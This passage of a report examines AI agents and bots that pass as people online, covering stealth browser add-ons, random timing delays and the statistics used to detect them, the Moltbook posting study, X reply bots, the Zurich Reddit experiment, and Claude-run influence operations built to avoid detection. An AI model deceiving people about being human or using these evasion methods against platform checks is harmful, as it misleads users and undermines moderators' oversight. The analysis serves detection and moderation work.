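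Openly advertising a disguise can improve an add-on's rating under this standard, because the person who installs it knows what to expect. The audit does not assess whether the add-on deceives the websites it visits, so a rating does not show whether ClawHub objects to evasion or whether those websites allow the add-on.

ClawHub's content rules on evasion have become less specific. An older version of OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* banned "Cloudflare or anti-bot evasion", CAPTCHA bypass and stealth scraping designed to defeat protections. Its examples of unacceptable add-ons included one for cultivating Reddit or Twitter accounts "with undetectable automation". The later *Acceptable Usage* page still bans "automation built to avoid detection", alongside spam bots and fake engagement, but no longer names anti-bot evasion or CAPTCHA bypass. Neither version is dated, and their order is an inference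 from archived copies.

A promise that websites will "never detect it's a bot" seems to break both versions of the rules. Scrapers are easier to defend under the newer version, which now bans avoiding detection only under the heading of platform abuse and ban evasion. A publisher could argue that reading public pages is not abuse. Signed-in users can report listings that break the rules, according to OpenClaw's *API and trust*, and publishers may be able to appeal. An add-on's presence on the site does not show that ClawHub approves of it, because it may not have been reviewed yet.

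### How common stealth add-ons are

No published survey appears to have counted stealth add-ons. Two large studies of agent marketplaces focused instead on add-ons that harm the people who install them. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed highly malicious add-ons from a scan of an archived copy of ClawHub, including some that installed malware or stole data. The true number was probably higher, because the researchers did not have time to check by hand everything their scanner flagged.

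*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) processed 98,380 add-ons and confirmed 157 as malicious. Its section on how attackers "evade detection" covers ways of keeping a harmful add-on hidden, not ways of making an agent pass as a person. The analysis took about 72 hours on one server, so a similar count of stealth add-ons seems feasible. Searching for words such as "stealth" would not be enough, because developers also use them for privacy and testing tools.

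Traffic statistics do not fill this gap. Wang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare estimate that AI bots made 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025, but this can include only the bots that Cloudflare recognised. Cloudflare would count a well-disguised agent as a human visitor.

### Who uses these tools, and whether they work

The counters on marketplace pages are a poor measure of use. The page for Agent Browser Stealth shows 663 of what are apparently downloads, but only seven installations. The Scrapling page shows 311 apparent downloads and two installations. Some downloads may come from security scanners or from sites that copy the marketplace. Operators who installed an add-on may also never have run it on a platform that restricts bots.

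Press reports give somewhat better evidence that operators install such tools. *OpenClaw Users Are Using Scrapling to Bypass Cloudflare and Other Anti-Bot Systems* relays a WIRED report that some users combine OpenClaw with Scrapling, a free program for collecting data from websites, to get past defences such as Cloudflare's Turnstile. The report concerns scraping, not social media accounts. It is unclear how much difference Scrapling makes, since OpenClaw got past every defence in the tests by Fayolle and colleagues.

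Companies that sell stealth tools and companies that sell bot detection both publish test results, and those results conflict. *Ranking the most undetectable AI agents* (Meier, 2026) reported that Foil, a company that sells bot detection, had caught every attempt by the commercial stealth browsers it tested. The browsers tried to sign up for a service that Foil itself protected. The results for one product came from only 20 attempts, too few to rule out an occasional success.

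Browser Use's *Stealth benchmark* reports a success rate of about 85% for the company's own product in one comparison. By the company's own figures, about 15% of attempts failed, which does not fit the earlier promise of browsers "undetectable as automation". The company says readers should not trust benchmarks "blindly", because sites change their defences and proxy quality varies by the hour.

The two companies' results can both be accurate, because they involve different sites and defences. An agent can only be undetectable to a particular detector at a particular time. Independent tests also had mixed results. Fayolle and colleagues found that stealth modes sometimes made agents easier to detect. Nilforushan and colleagues built a disguised research agent that drew no flags in 12 sessions, though they caution that this result covers only the checks they used.

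## Random delays and what posting times reveal

The even 45-second gaps between comments exposed Soerensen's agent. Random delays are the obvious way to hide such a pattern, but they change only the length of each gap. The account may still post at the same average pace all night, and several accounts run by the same operator may still act at almost the same moment. Anyone who reads a forum can see when an account posts, so moderators and researchers can study these gaps without the site's own records. They would need those records to study keystrokes or mouse movements.

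### What random delays change

Software that repeats a task usually runs on a timer. The timer in OpenClaw, the open-source agent described earlier, is called the heartbeat. By default, it wakes the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., *Form Without Function*, 2026). An agent that posted each time it woke would post every half hour, day and night.

Timing jitter is random variation added to the delays between automated actions. Programmers also use it for reasons unrelated to disguise, such as preventing thousands of programs from contacting a server in the same second. Jitter alone therefore does not show that an operator meant to deceive anyone.

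The coefficient of variation measures how uneven a set of gaps is:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps between posts typically lie from their mean. Dividing it by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which can be compared between an account that posts every hour and one that posts every week. If all the gaps are equal, the coefficient is 0.

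Suppose that a moderator is checking an account that posts about every 30 minutes. The operator has added jitter, so each gap is equally likely to have any length between 25 and 35 minutes. The standard deviation of such a uniform distribution is the width of the range divided by the square root of 12:

standard deviation = 10 ÷ √12 ≈ 2.9 minutes

coefficient of variation = 2.9 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.10

Events that occur at random at a constant rate (a Poisson process) have a coefficient of 1. The account's timing is therefore much closer to perfectly regular than to random, even though its gaps all differ.

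This jitter would prevent a search for identical gaps from finding the schedule, but a list of all the gaps would still reveal it. In a week the account makes about 336 posts, and every gap is between 25 and 35 minutes. The random variations largely cancel out over a day, so on almost every day the account makes between 47 and 49 posts, including one or two between three and four in the morning.

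### How people space their posts

People tend to post in bursts. Someone may write four replies over lunch and not return until the following evening. *A Time Decoupling Approach for Studying Forum Dynamics* (2012) found that forum users' posts and replies had many short gaps within bursts and a few very long ones between them. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very long gaps are far more common than in a Poisson process. *Understanding the Heavy Tailed Dynamics in Human Behavior* (2015) found the same for individual Twitter users.

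*Scheduling Broadcasts in a Network of Timelines* (2016) measured how quickly gaps between microblog posts become rarer as they get longer. For much of the range, the probability density of a gap of length τ was proportional to τ^−1.33, so it fell about 21-fold for each tenfold increase in length. In a Poisson process, the density soon falls much more steeply. If the average gap were 30 minutes, only about one gap in 22,000 would last more than five hours, but a person usually leaves a gap that long every night while sleeping.

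Sleep does not fully explain the bursts. *On the origin of burstiness in human behavior* (2016) found a strong daily cycle in Wikipedia editing, but the gaps between edits had a similar heavy-tailed distribution in every hour of the day it compared. *Stationarity of the inter-event power-law distributions* (2016) reports the same for Twitter and Wikipedia. According to *On Online Attention Dynamics* (2022), the likely cause is that people attend to some tasks at once and leave others for days.

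The jittered account in the example has neither the bursts nor the nightly break. An account that posts through every hour of the day for a week is almost certainly automated or shared by several people, as a customer service account might be. But an automated account can also have bursts and quiet nights, so these patterns do not show that a person is posting.

### The Moltbook heartbeat study

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that resembles Reddit, opened in January 2026. Posts in which agents seemed to claim consciousness or start religions soon made headlines. Only agents were supposed to post, so observers wanted to know which posts the agents had produced on their own and which people had prompted. Security researchers had found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a flaw let anyone post as any agent.

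Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use timing to separate posts that agents made on their own from posts that people prompted. Moltbook instructed OpenClaw agents to check the site at intervals of four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post fairly regularly, while a person telling it to post would break the rhythm. Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals between each account's posts, leaving out comments because agents can reply at once when someone mentions them. Accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 were classed as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous.

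Li published two versions of the study five days apart, and the results changed considerably.

| | First version, 7 February | Later version, 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Fewest posts an account needed | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous (below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Ambiguous (0.5 to 1) | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced (above 1) | 36.8% | 54.8% |

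Li attributes the change to the exclusion of comments and the longer observation period. The higher minimum number of posts probably contributed too. An account with three posts has only two gaps, which may be similar by chance. Two gaps from a Poisson process produce a coefficient below 0.5 about 35% of the time, and four gaps still do so about 13% of the time. Some of the accounts that Li classed as autonomous may therefore have posted at regular intervals only by chance.

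Li also traced six themes from the headlines to the first accounts that posted about them, and found that none of these accounts posted at clearly regular intervals. From this and other evidence, Li concluded that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven. This conclusion depends on whether irregular timing indicates a human prompt. Li had no posts of known origin and so could not check this directly.

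The indirect checks are also weak. In the first version, irregular accounts were somewhat more likely to post promotional content and to belong to owners with no Twitter followers. In the later version, neither post content nor owner profiles were significantly associated with timing. Li interprets this to mean that timing measures a separate aspect of human involvement. That is possible, and the later version analyzed content more crudely. But the first version had cited these associations as support for the method, and the later version lacks that support.

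Li's main remaining evidence comes from an outage at the end of January, when a security breach took Moltbook offline and operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that people returned first. But Li carried both percentages over from the first version, although the new classification had raised the overall share to 54.8%. The later version also reports that 47.9% of accounts were regular in the days after the restart, and explains this by saying that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before people did, which contradicts the first explanation. Since every agent needed someone to reconnect it, an agent's early return may show only that its operator was paying attention.

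The outage could also have distorted the coefficients. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap, the length Li gives for the outage. With 60 regular gaps and one long one, its coefficient is about 1.09, so Li's method would class it as human-influenced. Li mentions no correction for this in the method section of the first version.

A change in Moltbook's instructions could have had a similar effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies and found that the site shortened the interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, during Li's study period. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for five days and then exactly every 30 minutes for five more would have a coefficient of about 1.24, which exceeds the threshold even though no person prompted any of the posts. Real agents did not post at every check, so this example does not show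 how many accounts Li misclassified. A defender could reduce the problem by calculating the coefficient separately for the periods before and after a known interruption.

### Automated accounts with irregular timing

Other studies of Moltbook found plainly automated accounts with very uneven timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of a 40-day period. They counted a coefficient of 0.7 or more as irregular, and 99 of the 100 accounts were irregular by that measure. Yet about 26% of the gaps between actions were shorter than one second. The most active account made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These accounts acted in bursts faster than any person could manage and then fell silent, which produced the high coefficients. Unlike Li's later version, this study included comments, so its result does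 not directly contradict Li's percentages.

Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, criticises Li's inference. Lewis accepts that regular posting at all hours is good evidence of automation but argues that irregular posting does not prove that the author is human. An agent may act off schedule because someone has mentioned it, because the site has temporarily limited its requests, or because its owner's laptop has shut down. It may also check the site and decide not to post.

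Dominus, an account Lewis uses as an example, seems to have written the post about error correction that Li identifies as the start of the consciousness theme. Li classed that post's author as irregular. Lewis found that Dominus had published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. A person may still have prompted the original post, but the account's uneven posting times did not mean that a person was writing everything it published.

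Daily rhythms on Moltbook are just as hard to interpret. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that 54.8% of posts appeared in the six busiest hours of the day, compared with the 25% expected if posts were spread evenly. Some of this pattern may come from people posting through agents' accounts, or from agents running on computers that their owners switch off at night. Posting through every night for a week is therefore much stronger evidence of automation than a nightly pause is of a person.

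Regular timing does not rule out human direction either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An operator could instruct an agent to promote a cryptocurrency every four hours and never intervene again. Li's method would class the account as autonomous, although a person had chosen its message and schedule. Li acknowledges that an operator could also prompt an agent by hand at regular intervals.

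### Accounts that act together

Random delays may hide the rhythm of one account but still leave evidence that several accounts are connected. If the same program runs them all, they may repeatedly post in the same discussions within seconds of each other. A defender can find such groups by comparing posting times across accounts.

Li found four Moltbook accounts that had together written 131,399 comments, about 32% of all those collected up to 5 February. Nearly all of the comments with readable times appeared on that day. On 877 posts, at least two of the four accounts commented, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. If two unconnected accounts each commented at a random moment in the hour after a post appeared, the median gap would be about 18 minutes.

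The timing is good evidence that the four accounts were connected, but it does not show how many people ran them, so Li goes too far in saying the evidence establishes that one person controlled all four. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that about half of all first comments on Moltbook arrived within a minute of the post, so unrelated agents often reacted to the same post at nearly the same time. That explanation fits these four accounts less well, because on average they commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared. Li also found that their comments were more varied than usual, and acknowledged that this could point to several operators.

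Legitimate accounts can also post at the same time. A company may publish the same announcement through ten regional accounts at nine o'clock, and thousands of football fans may post within seconds of a goal. Close timing is more suspicious when it happens repeatedly, on obscure posts, and among supposedly unconnected accounts.

### What sellers of automation say

PhantomBuster, which sells tools that automate activity on LinkedIn, warns customers not to rely on random delays. In *What ‘human-like’ actually means for LinkedIn automation (it’s not random delays)* (2026), the company calls the idea that such delays make automation safe "oversimplified", arguing that they change the timing of actions but leave other repeated patterns in place.

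PhantomBuster has a commercial interest in this argument. Anyone can add a random delay at almost no cost, and the article presents the company's own scheduling and pacing features as a better solution. It gives no test results, and its account of how LinkedIn detects automation does not come from LinkedIn. The company also says that no tool can guarantee safety, which is somewhat more credible because saying so does not help sell its product.

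Nilforushan and colleagues were not selling an automation tool, so their earlier finding that a disguised agent's timing still differed from a person's is better evidence.

### Honest schedules and short histories

Many honest accounts also post on a schedule. A newspaper may queue its stories for the day, a shop owner may write a week of posts in advance, and a weather service may publish a forecast every hour. These accounts can have lower coefficients than the jittered account in the example. A platform that suspended every account below some threshold would catch these accounts and might miss agents that post in bursts.

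The coefficient also does not show what an account claims to be. An account labelled as a bot deceives nobody by posting a forecast every hour. The same regularity is more troubling in an account that claims to belong to a customer who loves a certain newsletter, though the account holder may be using a scheduling tool. A moderator can reasonably use timing to decide which accounts to examine, and should then consider what the account says about itself, what it promotes and whether its owner can explain the pattern.

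Accounts with few posts are much harder to assess. Li could not classify 82% of the accounts on Moltbook because they had posted fewer than five times. On an ordinary forum, a planted recommendation may be one of only two or three posts an account makes, which is too few to show a pattern in its posting times.

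## Automated accounts that pass as people on social media

Most of the best-documented disguised accounts on social media were discovered by means other than their posting times. Researchers caught some with a trap, an AI company found others in its own records, and one group of operators told moderators what it had done. Not all of these accounts were AI agents, and only some of their operators clearly tried to evade detection.

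### Reply bots on X

People who mention a problem with a cryptocurrency wallet on X often get offers of help from strangers. Many of these offers come from automated accounts that watch for words such as the wallet name "metamask" and reply to whoever uses them. *TBTrackerX*, a paper by Akhtar, Masood and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, calls these accounts trigger bots or "TB agents".

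To study automated accounts, the researchers set up a honeytrap, an account that exists only to attract bots. Every 12 hours in March 2024, it posted short messages such as "I need help with my metamask account", each containing one of ten trigger words. The researchers never answered the replies. In 30 days they collected 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts, along with up to 100 other recent replies by each account.

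| Trigger words | What the accounts offered | Accounts | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| metamask, trustwallet, hacked | Fake technical support | 1,201 | 2,019 |
| IPTV, shrooms | Pirated television, illegal drugs | 724 | 1,072 |
| cashapp, sugar daddy | Fake gifts of money | 504 | 977 |
| logo, graphic designer, essay | Design and writing services | 247 | 384 |

The groups add up to slightly more than 2,647 accounts, probably because some accounts responded to words from more than one group. The researchers classify the last group as benign and the others as malicious.

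Nearly all the accounts had a profile picture. Those offering fake support usually gave an email address that supposedly belonged to a helpdesk. Many had followers that looked just as artificial, each of which had a single post and followed about 250 accounts.

More than 75% of the accounts offering gifts posted bursts of at least five replies with no more than 15 seconds between them, while more than 80% of the fake support accounts left gaps of five minutes or longer. Akhtar and colleagues interpret the longer gaps as a deliberate attempt to look human, but they could also occur because a bot that waits for a particular word posts nothing when nobody uses it. The longer gaps did not clearly help accounts avoid suspension. By December 2024, X had suspended 67% of the fake support accounts and 65% of those offering gifts.

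X had not suspended 640 of the malicious accounts. When the researchers checked these again in January 2025, they found that most had stopped replying by August 2024. The paper describes this as dormancy, a way for an account to outlast the platform's checks after a campaign, but the operators may have had no further use for the accounts. Silence followed by renewed activity would be good evidence of dormancy. Many of the fake support accounts had also lost followers. The researchers attribute this to operators disconnecting the accounts from fake followers, but X would have caused the same loss by deleting those followers.

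A trigger bot is a script that reacts to a keyword, so the word "agent" in the paper does not mean that a language model chose what the accounts did. A language model may have written some of the replies, but the evidence is weak. Two programs for recognising AI-written text flagged 72% and 84% of the fake support accounts, but they also flagged 71% and 77% of the accounts offering design and writing services, many of which the researchers elsewhere describe as real individuals. In another test, replies were in the language of the trap's post even when the trigger word was in a different language, but machine translation could also explain this. Just over half of the fake support replies contained an email address in brackets, which suggests that a program filled in a template.

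The figure of 2,647 is not a reliable count of bots either. About 45% of the benign group's activity came through X's website, compared with under 2% in the malicious groups. One benign account also asked about the odd number at the end of the trap's posts, which a curious person or a language model might do but a simple script would not.

The researchers could not identify the operators. They counted each email address or other contact as a separate campaigner, and found 20 that were each promoted by at least ten fake support accounts. The shared contacts show that the accounts were coordinated, but one person can use many addresses, so there may be fewer than 20 operators.

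The researchers trained a classifier to tell malicious accounts from benign ones, and it had an F1 of 0.88. It did much worse with unfamiliar scams. When trained only on benign accounts and accounts offering gifts, it caught 24% of the fake support accounts. Adding 1% of the fake support accounts to the training data raised this to 73%, so a platform may need only a few examples to recognise a new campaign.

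### The University of Zurich experiment

Language models wrote all the comments in the experiment on r/changemyview. In their note to the moderators, the researchers described only that they had not disclosed this. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their extended abstract, shows that they also took steps that made the accounts more convincing as people.

Between November 2024 and March 2025 they commented on 1,061 posts whose authors had invited others to change their minds. They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

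- The models saw only the post.
- A model also studied the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could be tailored.
- A model trained on comments that had changed people's minds wrote the reply in the community's style.

In each case the system drafted 16 replies, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted it after a random delay.

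The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments, which may include further replies in the same discussions. The number of accounts is less clear, as the researchers wrote of "multiple accounts" while Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* refers to dozens. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' statement quoted by Retraction Watch.

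On r/changemyview, people award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The AI comments earned a delta 17% of the time when the models received only the post, 18% when they tailored the reply to the post's author, and 9% when they copied the community's style. Ordinary users' comments earned one about 3% of the time.

These results have two weaknesses. The researchers left out 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone had deleted them, and they do not report whether they treated the human comments the same way. The invented identities may also have made the comments more persuasive. A claim about trauma is more convincing from someone who appears to have lived through it, so the experiment cannot separate the strength of the arguments from the effect of the lies.

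According to the researchers, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, though some may have suspected it without saying so. The experiment came to light only because the researchers told the moderators, who informed the community in late April 2025. Ho (2025) reported that Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that Reddit prepared "formal legal demands" against the researchers.

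The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. A moderator replied that the community had often helped researchers who asked first. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but described the risks as minimal and at first defended publication. The researchers later dropped the study.

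The random delay, a form of timing jitter, would have prevented suspiciously fast replies. The researchers do not explain why they used it, and they may have wanted a fairer comparison with human comments. The invented identities were deceptive, but their main purpose may have been to persuade readers rather than to get past Reddit's checks.

### Influence operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an influence service for paying clients that left more of the decisions to a model than the Zurich experiment did, where a person approved every comment. The service ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with an invented character and political views. Claude wrote the accounts' comments and decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Of the cases in this section, this one most clearly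 involved AI agents on a large social network.

Anthropic's researchers, quoted by the security news site The Hacker News (2025), also found that the operators kept a structured record of each character so that the account behaved consistently, in patterns "mimicking authentic human behavior". The operators told the accounts to respond with humour and sarcasm when other users accused them of being bots. This might reassure a suspicious reader, though it would not fool bot-detection software.

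Anthropic found the operation by monitoring use of its own model, and banned the operator. Anthropic identified at least four campaigns for different clients. The campaigns' messages resembled those of state-backed campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm who had paid for the work. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. These figures do not measure how many people believed the accounts were human or changed their minds.

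Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine more influence operations. Among these, the strongest evidence of deliberate evasion comes from a commercial system aimed at voters in Malaysia, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul. The system managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X, prepared each one to look real before using it in a campaign, and included functions for avoiding X's detection. The operators used Claude to build and run it.

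Whether the disguise worked is much less certain. On their own dashboards, the operators credited the network with millions of views for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figure. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread from the fake accounts into real communities.

Anthropic traced another network to a French advertising agency. The network had about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the sites' stories. The agency used Claude to rewrite the same news for audiences with different politics. The timing of the articles helped expose the network. On one day in September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Most of the network's output drew little visible response from real readers.

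A smaller operation imitated one real person. The operators copied an Iranian activist's Telegram account, had Claude learn the activist's style from about 8,400 posts, and then used Claude to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know they were talking to an AI. Many of the usual signs of a fake account, such as an unknown name or an unfamiliar writing style, would not have helped them. The agent's stored instructions also included ways to avoid detection. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, but could not establish how far the group controlled it centrally.

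### Promotional posts on X and Reddit

Some operators use the same method for politics and advertising. Anthropic found someone in Kenya who had Claude turn prepared political talking points into batches of 50 posts for X and told it to make them look like spontaneous remarks by ordinary people. The operator used the same template to advertise shops and other retail brands. Anthropic began investigating after a tip from OpenAI, which had seen related activity on its own service.

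In several sessions, Claude formatted the posts so they were easy to copy, which suggests that someone pasted them into X by hand. If so, AI wrote the advertisements, but the accounts that posted them were not automated. Software that looks for automated behaviour might then find nothing unusual, although the posts would still deceive readers about who was speaking and why.

Many of the 2026 reports about Reddit concern brands that plant recommendations there for chatbots to repeat. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have deals to use Reddit's content, and chatbots cite the site unusually often, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026).

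"AI marketing" can mean that a language model wrote a post, or that the post is meant for a chatbot to find. Peptide sellers' covert posts on r/biohackers were aimed at chatbots, but an employee could have typed them. RedRover offers "an army of agents", so automated posting is for sale, but the offer doesn't show which posts came from agents. Moderators can recognise a campaign by its repeated products and phrases, but they can't tell from the repetition alone whether software wrote the posts, because an agency's staff could just as easily repeat themselves.

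These reports are good evidence of hidden advertising but much weaker evidence of hidden automation. Soerensen's agent on Hacker News is a better-documented example of automated comments because the operator described how it worked.

### Which operators tried to evade detection

The table compares the main cases. Evasion here includes attempts to get past moderators and suspicious users as well as software.

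| Case | Did a language model choose the accounts' actions? | Evidence of evasion | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply bots on X | Not shown | Moderate: reworded templates and fake followers | Researchers' trap |
| Zurich experiment | Partly; people approved each comment | Moderate: invented identities and random delays | Researchers told the moderators |
| Paid influence service, 2025 | Yes | Strong: prepared answers to accusations of being a bot | Anthropic's monitoring |
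| Malaysian election system | Unclear; Claude helped build and run it | Very strong: functions for avoiding detection | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Kenyan posts on X | Probably not | Weak: posts written to look spontaneous | Tip from OpenAI |
| Brands' posts on Reddit | Usually unknown | Weak: hidden commercial interest | Moderators and reporters |

The evidence is strongest where investigators have the operator's instructions or software. With the reply bots, researchers had to infer the purpose from public behaviour, and most of that behaviour has more than one explanation. For example, a bot may reword a message to get it past a spam filter or to make it fit the post it answers.

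None of these cases is a clear example of non-disclosure alone. Soerensen's agent comes closer, since it posted at fixed intervals that anyone could have noticed. The Zurich experiment looked similar when only the researchers' note to the moderators was public, but other documents showed the invented identities and the delay. Other cases that now look like simple non-disclosure may also involve disguises that nobody has found.

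### An experiment with known bots

Nobody knows how many disguised accounts escape notice on a real platform, but researchers who run their own platform can count them because they put the bots there. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) uses data from such an experiment to compare how well people and software find bots that adapt to avoid detection.

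The experiment ran for five days on DartPost, a research platform resembling Twitter, with 225 accounts for human participants and 80 for bots. Four programs each controlled 20 bots and promoted one opinion, such as support for a wealth tax. At each step, a program chose whether a bot would post, like something, follow someone or do nothing. The programs had learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives numerical rewards or penalties. They were rewarded for winning human followers and shifting opinions, and penalized when an automated detector suspended a bot. They were not AI agents in the sense used here, because no language model chose their actions.

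Only 86 of the 225 recruits took an active part, 32 daily and 54 occasionally. The researchers asked participants to spend at least half an hour a day on the platform and then list the accounts they suspected. Nobody told them whether they were right, and their performance did not measurably improve over the five days.

Altogether they reported 77 accounts, of which 42 were bots and 35 belonged to people. No one reported the other 38 bots. Accounts with more reports were more likely to be bots. Of those with one report, 47% were bots, compared with 63% of those with two and six of the seven with four.

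La Gatta and colleagues then compared these reports with AI detectors and tried several ways of combining the two. The detectors in the table had been trained on part of the experiment's data.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's reports, giving more weight to better reporters | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Best single AI detector | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| AI detectors combined by weighted average | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
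| People and AI combined by weighted average | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| People and AI combined by voting | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The researchers conclude that people and AI work best together, citing mainly the voting method's F1 of 0.80. Either that figure is too high or the precision or recall in the same row is too low, because F1 can never exceed the average of those two, which here is about 0.74. This limit also holds when the results of several tests are averaged. In the weighted averages, whose figures are consistent, adding people's reports raised F1 only from 0.75 to 0.76. It raised precision from 0.83 to 0.87, which is more useful because fewer people are wrongly flagged.

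The comparison also favours detectors trained on the experiment's data, because a platform facing a new campaign has no labelled examples of its bots. Without that training, the two detectors with the highest scores classified all or nearly all accounts as bots, which would make them useless in practice. People had no such training, but the method in the table weights their reports by their accuracy in the same experiment. A platform could do this only if it had checked its users' earlier reports.

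The detector that called every account a bot had a precision of 51%, so about half of the accounts in that comparison must have been bots, although bots made up only 26% of the accounts on DartPost. According to the paper, the human reports were scored on all 305 accounts, but their accuracy figures fit a smaller group of 166 (the 80 bots and the 86 active participants). On a platform with a lower share of bots, the same error rates would produce a much lower precision.

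The participants were also unusual. They were paid, 84% of the recruits were men, and almost all had a university degree. They knew they were looking for bots, while most social media users are not thinking about them. However, moderators of a small forum may know its regular members well enough to notice a stranger that DartPost's participants would have missed.

### Why no reliable estimate exists

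The known cases are a biased sample because careless operators are easier to catch. Suppose a forum has 50 crude bots and 500 well-disguised ones, and its moderators find 80% of the crude bots and 2% of the disguised ones. They would find 40 crude bots and 10 disguised ones, so crude bots would make up four-fifths of the known cases but less than a tenth of the bots on the forum.

A second forum with the same moderators has 60 crude bots and no disguised ones, and the moderators find 48 of them. They report almost the same number of bots on both forums, although the first has about nine times as many.

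Comparing two detection methods does not necessarily solve the problem. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch:

estimated total = first catch × second catch ÷ number caught both times

If software searched the first forum independently, with the same success rates as the moderators, it would also find about 50 bots. About 32 would be on both lists, nearly all of them crude. The formula would give 50 × 50 ÷ 32, or about 78 bots, when the true number is 550. The formula works only if every bot is about equally easy to catch, and evasion is meant to make some bots much harder to catch than others.

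Each source of evidence also covers only part of the problem. The trap on X attracted accounts that responded to ten words, mostly in English, in one month of 2024. Anthropic sees only operators who use Claude and cannot observe an operation once it is live. It publishes cases because they are notable, so they may not be typical. The Zurich accounts would probably have remained unknown if the researchers had not disclosed them, and a commercial operator has no reason to do the same.

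Almost half of the accounts that participants reported as bots on DartPost belonged to people. A platform that counted every reported account as a bot could overestimate the number of crude bots and still miss most of the disguised ones.

Enforcement figures count what a platform removes, so they don't show how many bots it has. Reddit's systems remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026), but one operator can cast thousands of votes, and people can cast fake votes by hand. A rise in removals could mean more bots or better detection.

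An estimate for one platform also cannot be applied to another. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies influence campaigns, tested services that sell fake comments. After 72 hours, the number of comments on Instagram was 340% of what the researchers had expected, compared with about 25% on X, 21% on YouTube and zero on TikTok. The centre also found platforms' public reporting inconsistent, which makes their own figures hard to compare.

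A better estimate would start from a random sample of accounts, including those nobody suspects. Platforms are best placed to draw such a sample. Investigators would then need evidence that is hard to fake, such as an interview with the account's owner or the owner's records of the software they use. Even then, many owners might refuse to take part, especially those with something to hide.

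## What platforms allow and how they enforce it

X and Reddit both updated their automation rules in 2026. Both allow automated accounts but forbid them to pass as people. An account that doesn't disclose its automation breaks the rules on either site, even if it doesn't try to evade detection. The companies differ more in what a disclosed agent may do and in how they treat an account they suspect.

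### The rules of X and Reddit

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, allow software to post news, weather reports or jokes. However, an account may send an automated reply only to someone who has clearly invited it, for example by replying to one of the account's own posts. X bans automated likes and automated replies based on keyword searches alone, the method the "metamask" bots used. Reply bots that use AI need X's written approval first.

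X requires automation to go through its official API. An agent that operates the website through a browser breaks the rules whatever it posts, and X may permanently suspend its account. In its developer guidelines as of May 2026, X also tells operators to label automated accounts, name the operator in the profile and link to a human-managed account. The same guidelines ban "impersonating humans" and "hiding bot identity".

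Reddit's Rule 8 is "Don't break the site". In a clarification published by June 2026, Reddit used "app" to mean bots, AI agents and all other accounts that no person operates. Apps must register and identify themselves. An agent may post from a single labelled account but may not create accounts. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy*, from late 2025, also prohibits using the same account for an app and for personal posts.

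| | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Is automation allowed? | Yes for posts; replies only by invitation; no likes | Yes, from a registered app account |
| By what route? | Official API only | Reddit's Developer Platform, or the API with approval until March 2027 |
| Is a label required? | Yes, "Automated", with the operator's name | Yes, "App" |
| Is approval required? | Yes, for AI reply bots | Yes, for access to data through the API |
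| Is evading detection a breach? | Yes: operators may not hide a bot's identity | Yes: apps may not circumvent labels or safety mechanisms |
| Date of the rules | April and May 2026 | April and June 2026; API timetable from October 2026 |

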